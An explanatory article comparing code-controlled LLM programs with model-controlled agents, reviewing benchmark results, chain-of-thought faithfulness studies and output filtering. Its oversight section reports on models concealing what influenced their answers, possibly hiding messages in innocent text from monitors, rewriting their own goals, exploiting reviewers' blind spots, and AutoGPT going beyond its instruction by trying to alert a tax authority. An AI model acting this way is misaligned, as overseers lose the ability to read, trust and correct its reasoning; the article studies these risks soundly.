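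Their design is more flexible than a fixed sequence. The code can branch on a model's judgment, and a call can start functions that make further calls. Each call's prompt includes the calls above it in full but only short summaries of finished ones, so the prompt grows with the depth of the nesting and not with the number of steps. The code still guarantees only the order of the steps. If the model wrongly judges that a check has passed, the program will take the wrong branch.

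Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model without their program scored 72.1%, and the best system they list scored 80.4%, both with a limit of 100 steps.

This is weaker evidence than the COBOL study because the leaderboard systems differ in their prompts, tools and other details as well as in what controls the loop. The overall scores may also cover different tasks, since the 86.8% comes from three areas of the benchmark (the Chrome browser, the operating system and work across several applications) and the leaderboard's overall scores appear to cover all of it. The scores within each area are a fairer comparison and still favor the program. On work across several applications, for example, it scored 80.0%, compared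 with 60.2% for Sonnet 4.6 alone. But a developer can also tailor a program to the areas being tested, and the comparison can't separate that advantage from the effect of program control.

### The case for letting the model decide

The 37% calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected. A capable model can notice that a test has failed, work out why and try something else, which may explain its higher share of perfect COBOL translations. Models now plan and finish long software tasks this way, without anyone writing out the steps. When the right steps are unknown, as in the falling sales example in the first section, a fixed procedure can consistently give wrong results. Qi and colleagues concede that model control may be better for exploratory work without a known structure.

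*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) challenges program control even where the steps are known. It reports that putting the whole procedure in the model's prompt worked better than having an orchestration framework manage the steps, and it attributes many known failures of such systems to the orchestration. *LLM-as-Code* gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. Length may explain some of the disagreement. A model can keep track of a short customer-service procedure, but the models that failed at the Towers of Hanoi had to produce hundreds of moves in one continuous output.

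*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) complicates the choice, because its model decides what to do but code carries it out. The system stores a long input as a variable in a Python session, and the model at first sees only basic information about it, such as its length and opening characters. The model then writes code that inspects the input, splits it and calls a model on the parts, possibly in a loop. Intermediate results stay in variables, and the model sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints before it writes more. It continues until it sets a variable containing the final answer.

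Like an LLM program, the system has external state and exact loops, but nobody writes its program in advance. The model can change its approach after seeing the results, unlike the Planner in *Self-Steering Language Models*, which writes its program once. At a recursion depth of one, the called models only answer. At greater depths, they can also open Python sessions and make their own calls.

The May 2026 version of the paper gives these scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls on parts of the input. The last column is for OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that had the input in a file:

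| Task | GPT-5 alone | Recursive, depth 1 | Recursive, depth 3 | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 4.8 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on research, where the inputs run to at least six million tokens and do not fit in its context window. OpenCode did as well as the recursive system on research and on the code questions, so most of the gain on those tasks seems to come from keeping the input outside the prompt. Recursion made the biggest difference on pairs, where the inputs were only about 32,000 tokens long but the model had to consider nearly every combination of entries. Code can loop through all the combinations, which a model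 evidently can't do from memory.

Deeper recursion sometimes made results worse. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, going from depth one to three lowered the score on three of the four tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the code Qwen3-Coder wrote, which multiplied once the called models also began writing code.

Wang's reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), found similar harm with two other open models. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% alone, 42.1% at recursion depth one and 33.7% at depth two. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% at depth one and 55.0% at depth two. DeepSeek alone found a single phrase in a long text every time, taking 3.6 seconds. At depth two, it took 344.5 seconds and succeeded 70% of the time. When asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in one text, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

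These results come from single runs of 20 questions, so the differences between depths one and two on OOLONG are only one or two questions. DeepSeek's initial 0% is misleading because Wang found that it had reached the right answers but written them in the wrong format. The clearest finding is that Kimi K2, which could already do the task, got worse when it had to write a program for it.

### Knowing the procedure in advance

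The answer depends largely on whether someone knows the procedure before the run. The million-step study supplied the strategy, and the COBOL translations followed stages that software engineers already understood, so in both cases the code could enforce a procedure known to be right. For an unfamiliar task, the programmer would have to guess the procedure, and a model that can look at the problem first may guess better.

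In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, hints on how to break problems down improved GPT-5.2's results on a set of long reasoning problems. The model solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with the hints in its prompt. The hints helped most in computer science, where recursion alone had cut the score from 40.4% to 11.0% and the hints raised it to 46.0%. The model still wrote and ran the code, so people can contribute a known procedure without taking over the control flow.

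The knowledge can also come from a model. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes a workflow once, and the code handles each case without further model calls. This suits a company that processes thousands of similar invoices, because the company can test the code before using it and every invoice goes through the same steps. The approach does not suit cases that each need fresh judgment, where an LLM program would keep calling the model.

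As models improve, more tasks will probably move to model control, because better models make fewer mistakes and recover from more of them. Dingler replies that better models also lead people to build more ambitious systems, and that model quality alone does not solve problems such as how the parts fit together or what breaks after an update. This argument rests on an analogy with the history of software rather than on measurement, but it fits the COBOL results, where even models that could manage the whole job themselves did so at several times the cost and with worse failures.

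## Whether separate steps make reasoning easier to check

Schlag and colleagues also claim that splitting a task into steps can make the model's inference more interpretable, and that an LLM program can filter out toxic, biased or otherwise unwanted outputs, but they measure neither effect. They scored the tree search only on its final answers, so a chain of false or irrelevant steps that happened to end in the right "yes" or "no" counted as a success.

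### What there is to inspect

"Interpretable" could refer to the record of a run, to the faithfulness of the written steps, or to the computation inside the network.

An LLM program can provide the record with little extra work, because ordinary code handles every input and output. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Justin Reppert and colleagues present ICE, a tool that saves the prompt, output and source code of each call and displays the calls as a tree. They used it on a program that determines from reports of medical trials whether each trial used a placebo. One branch of the program listed the groups of patients and checked whether any had received a placebo. Another looked for the answer in each paragraph separately. Accuracy on 48 trials was 98%, up from 71% for a simpler program, and the records showed that almost all of the gain came from the paragraph branch.

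Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. A step can be true and relevant without influencing the answer, because the model may have reached the answer from the question alone and written steps to fit. The written record would be the same either way. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, finds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. The tree search's higher score is therefore not evidence that its steps explain its answers.

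Dividing a task into smaller steps leaves less of it to each model call, but the network's computation within each call stays hidden. Studying it requires other methods. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, combines corrupting the written steps with analyzing the model's internal states, which requires access to the model itself.

### What an auditor could check in The Police example

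In the reasoning chain about whether members of The Police could make lawful arrests, the first step lists the band's members. To check this step, a reader only has to compare four names with the paragraph OPT was given.

The next step, that the members are not police officers, is harder to check. An encyclopedia article about a rock band is unlikely to contain this statement, so OPT either inferred it or drew on its training. A strongly negative ΔP would suggest that the paragraph contributed to this step.

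The paragraphs the program did not use may be the most useful part of the record for checking the step about who may arrest people. If the ten selected paragraphs included the one about arrests by ordinary citizens, an auditor could find it in the record and dispute the conclusion.

The final "no" follows from the step before it, but the auditor can't tell whether OPT relied on that step, because the prompt also contained the question. The auditor could test this by changing the earlier step to say that the members could perform lawful arrests, then running the last call again. If the answer were still "no", something other than the written reasoning would have decided it. Schlag and colleagues report no such test. OPT scored about 50% when it answered directly, so the added paragraphs and steps probably changed many answers, but the score doesn't show which ones.

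### The closest early test

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 on one Anthropic assistant, which had the same base model as Claude 1.3. They used 300 questions from each of four sets: StrategyQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

They compared chain of thought with factored decomposition, in which the model splits a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate call that does not include the original question. If the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model answers when The Shins formed in one call and when Paramore formed in another. A last call includes the original question and both dates. They also tried a single-call version, in which the model writes the subquestions and their answers one after another in the same context.

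| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four tasks | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy, StrategyQA | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change in a biased context (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

In the corruption test, the model put a mistake into one step and rewrote the steps after it. The researchers then asked for a final answer based on the altered steps. If the answer rarely changes, the model can't be relying much on the steps it wrote.

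The bias measure adds a misleading cue to the prompt. In one version, every worked example had the answer "A", and in the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers found essentially no mention of either cue in the samples of reasoning they read, so a drop in accuracy means something influenced the answer without appearing in the explanation. The figures in the table average the two versions, but nearly all of the difference comes from the user's suggestion, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 points for chain of thought and 9.2 for factored decomposition.

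The single-call version achieved about four-fifths of the improvement on the corruption test, so most of that gain came from writing the reasoning as questions and answers rather than from making separate calls. On the bias test, however, it did worse than an ordinary chain of thought. Only separate calls made the model more resistant to the user's suggestion, presumably because the calls that answered the subquestions did not include it.

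Factored decomposition was still far from fully faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If the same share applies to factored decomposition, the model kept its old answer in at least half of those cases. The last call also repeats the original question, including any misleading suggestion, and the model can ignore the answers from earlier calls.

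Separate calls also lowered accuracy, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. In another test, factored decomposition made the model less likely to echo the user's political or philosophical views. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as greater faithfulness, because the subquestions probably didn't convey what the user believed.

### How far the result applies to LLM programs

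The result carries over only in part, because Schlag and colleagues' tree search shows OPT the original question at every step, so a misleading suggestion in the question would reach every call. Removing the question would cause another problem, since the program uses ΔQ, the effect of the question on each step, to keep the reasoning on topic. Unlike OPT, the model Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested was finetuned as an assistant, and they warn that models without such finetuning may be more or less prone to unfaithful reasoning.

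Other LLM programs can hide the question from the model during some steps. *Large Language Model Programs* describes a 2022 system by Antonia Creswell and Murray Shanahan that gives each step only the information it needs, so the model can't learn to guess the answer from the question and skip the deduction.

*Iterated Decomposition* gives a more exact condition. If one call writes the reasoning and a second call gives the answer with no other information from which it could solve the task, the reasoning must be part of what caused the answer. For the Black Sea question, a program could ask the last call only whether something that reaches 1,000 meters down would get to the bottom of something 2,212 meters deep. The model couldn't use what it learned about the Black Sea in training, so its answer would have to depend on the two numbers. This still wouldn't explain how the earlier calls arrived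 at those numbers.

### Evidence from newer models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, but they still leave out things that influence them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which leading reasoning models often used hints in the prompt without saying so. Luo, Nahian and colleagues ran a similar test on two small open models, looking at questions where a hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted option. After a correction for chance, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the hint about 23% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12%.

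*RFEval* found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers consistently lowered the faithfulness of a model's reasoning when it followed supervised finetuning, in both model families compared. This may be because such training rewards a correct final answer even when the reasoning is incoherent. *ReFIne* (2025) tries to make reasoning more faithful by training a single model to disclose the information it relies on and to follow its stated plan.

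Luo and colleagues also retested factored decomposition on 100 questions from a dataset designed to bring out social biases. One question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material. For each detail in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often the model's explanations gave it as a reason. They calculated the correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if the explanations matched the real influences perfectly.

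| Model | Ordinary prompt | Factored decomposition | Removal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 |

Decomposition helped a little with every model, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the gains could be noise. On Qwen3.5-27B, it did not reduce the number of influential details that the explanations left out. Luo and colleagues point out that the model has the full question when it chooses the subquestions, so a bias can affect its choice. In an LLM program, a person writes the steps beforehand, so the model's bias can't affect which steps are chosen, but a detail can still bias any call that includes it.

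The removal method in the last column is a small LLM program. The model answers and explains, a second model deletes every detail that the explanation did not cite as a reason for the answer, and a fresh call answers the shortened question. This reduced the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6. It did not reduce them on Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different details each time it answered. On the questions with hints, the method raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Together with the 2023 results, this suggests that the information given to each call matters more than the number of calls. The largest model in the retest had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

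### Readable text as a means of oversight

Some AI safety researchers value separate steps because people can supervise the text passed between calls. *Iterated Decomposition* argues for this approach by contrasting it with training on outcomes, in which people reward a model for results they like. Training on outcomes works when good results are easy to recognize. A good forecast about the distant future is hard to recognize, so people may reward whatever looks convincing, and the model may learn to exploit their blind spots. If a system works through steps that people understand, they can check its assumptions and evidence instead of waiting for the outcome.

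The *RFEval* result on reinforcement learning fits this worry. In 2023 models were weak enough that complex tasks needed several calls anyway, but Reppert and colleagues expected training on outcomes to perform better eventually unless the tools for supervising steps improved. Models can now finish many long tasks without a program, so developers have less reason to use separate steps unless they want the oversight.

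Also in 2023, alignment researchers made a related argument about agents such as AutoGPT, a program that calls a model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Such agents keep their goals and plans in English, so a person can read them, and a separate call can review a plan before the agent acts on it. Because a new call starts without the earlier context, a model pursuing a hidden plan over many steps would have to pass it along in readable text. Supporters did not consider this a complete solution, because long runs produce more text than anyone can read and training might push models to hide messages in innocent-looking sentences.

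Critics replied that a model may not interpret a readable sentence the way people do. Researchers had found strings that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely, for reasons unrelated to any ordinary meaning. Later models did not have those particular flaws, so the finding is a reason for caution more than proof that oversight has failed.

Ordinary ambiguity in instructions is a more practical concern. Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, reported that he asked AutoGPT to find advisers advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it then also tried to alert the tax authority. A person could have read the instruction beforehand and not predicted this.

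The critics' other main objection was that a modular system is easier to modify, both for its developers and for the system itself. An agent that can edit its own prompts could change its goal by rewriting a sentence, whereas finding the right change to billions of network parameters would be very hard. The 2023 question-answering program does not have this problem, because OPT cannot edit the code. The objection is more relevant to recursive language models and other systems in which the model writes the program.

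*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors. Separate calls limit where such factors can enter, but the model can still leave them out of its text.

### Filtering unwanted outputs

Schlag and colleagues call a program "a simple and effective way" to add a safety mechanism. It is simple because code can send every output through a check before anyone sees it, and the model cannot skip it. How effective it is depends on how good the check is.

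A rule written in code gives the same result every time for the same input, but it covers only what its author specified. In the placebo study, a short list of keywords did almost as well as the full program at deciding whether a trial had used a placebo, with 94% accuracy against 98%. At describing the placebo, the keywords scored only 10%, while the program scored 65%. A safety filter based on a list of banned words has the same weakness, because it will miss dangerous advice in polite language.

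A model can judge meaning, but developers have to test its judgments separately. OPT's judgments of relevance, for example, were close to chance. In the placebo program, a check that ran reliably kept one branch from ever confirming a placebo. Whenever that branch, which examined groups of patients, found a likely placebo, the program prompted the model to decide whether the patients could have told which group they were in. The model answered every time that they might have.

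When unwanted outputs are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can block many more acceptable outputs than unwanted ones. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would block 95 harmful ones, miss five and block 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the blocked outputs would be harmless.

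Splitting the task can also make filtering harder. Three notes might each look harmless but together identify a private individual. A filter applied to one note at a time would pass all three, so the program also needs to check the combined answer.
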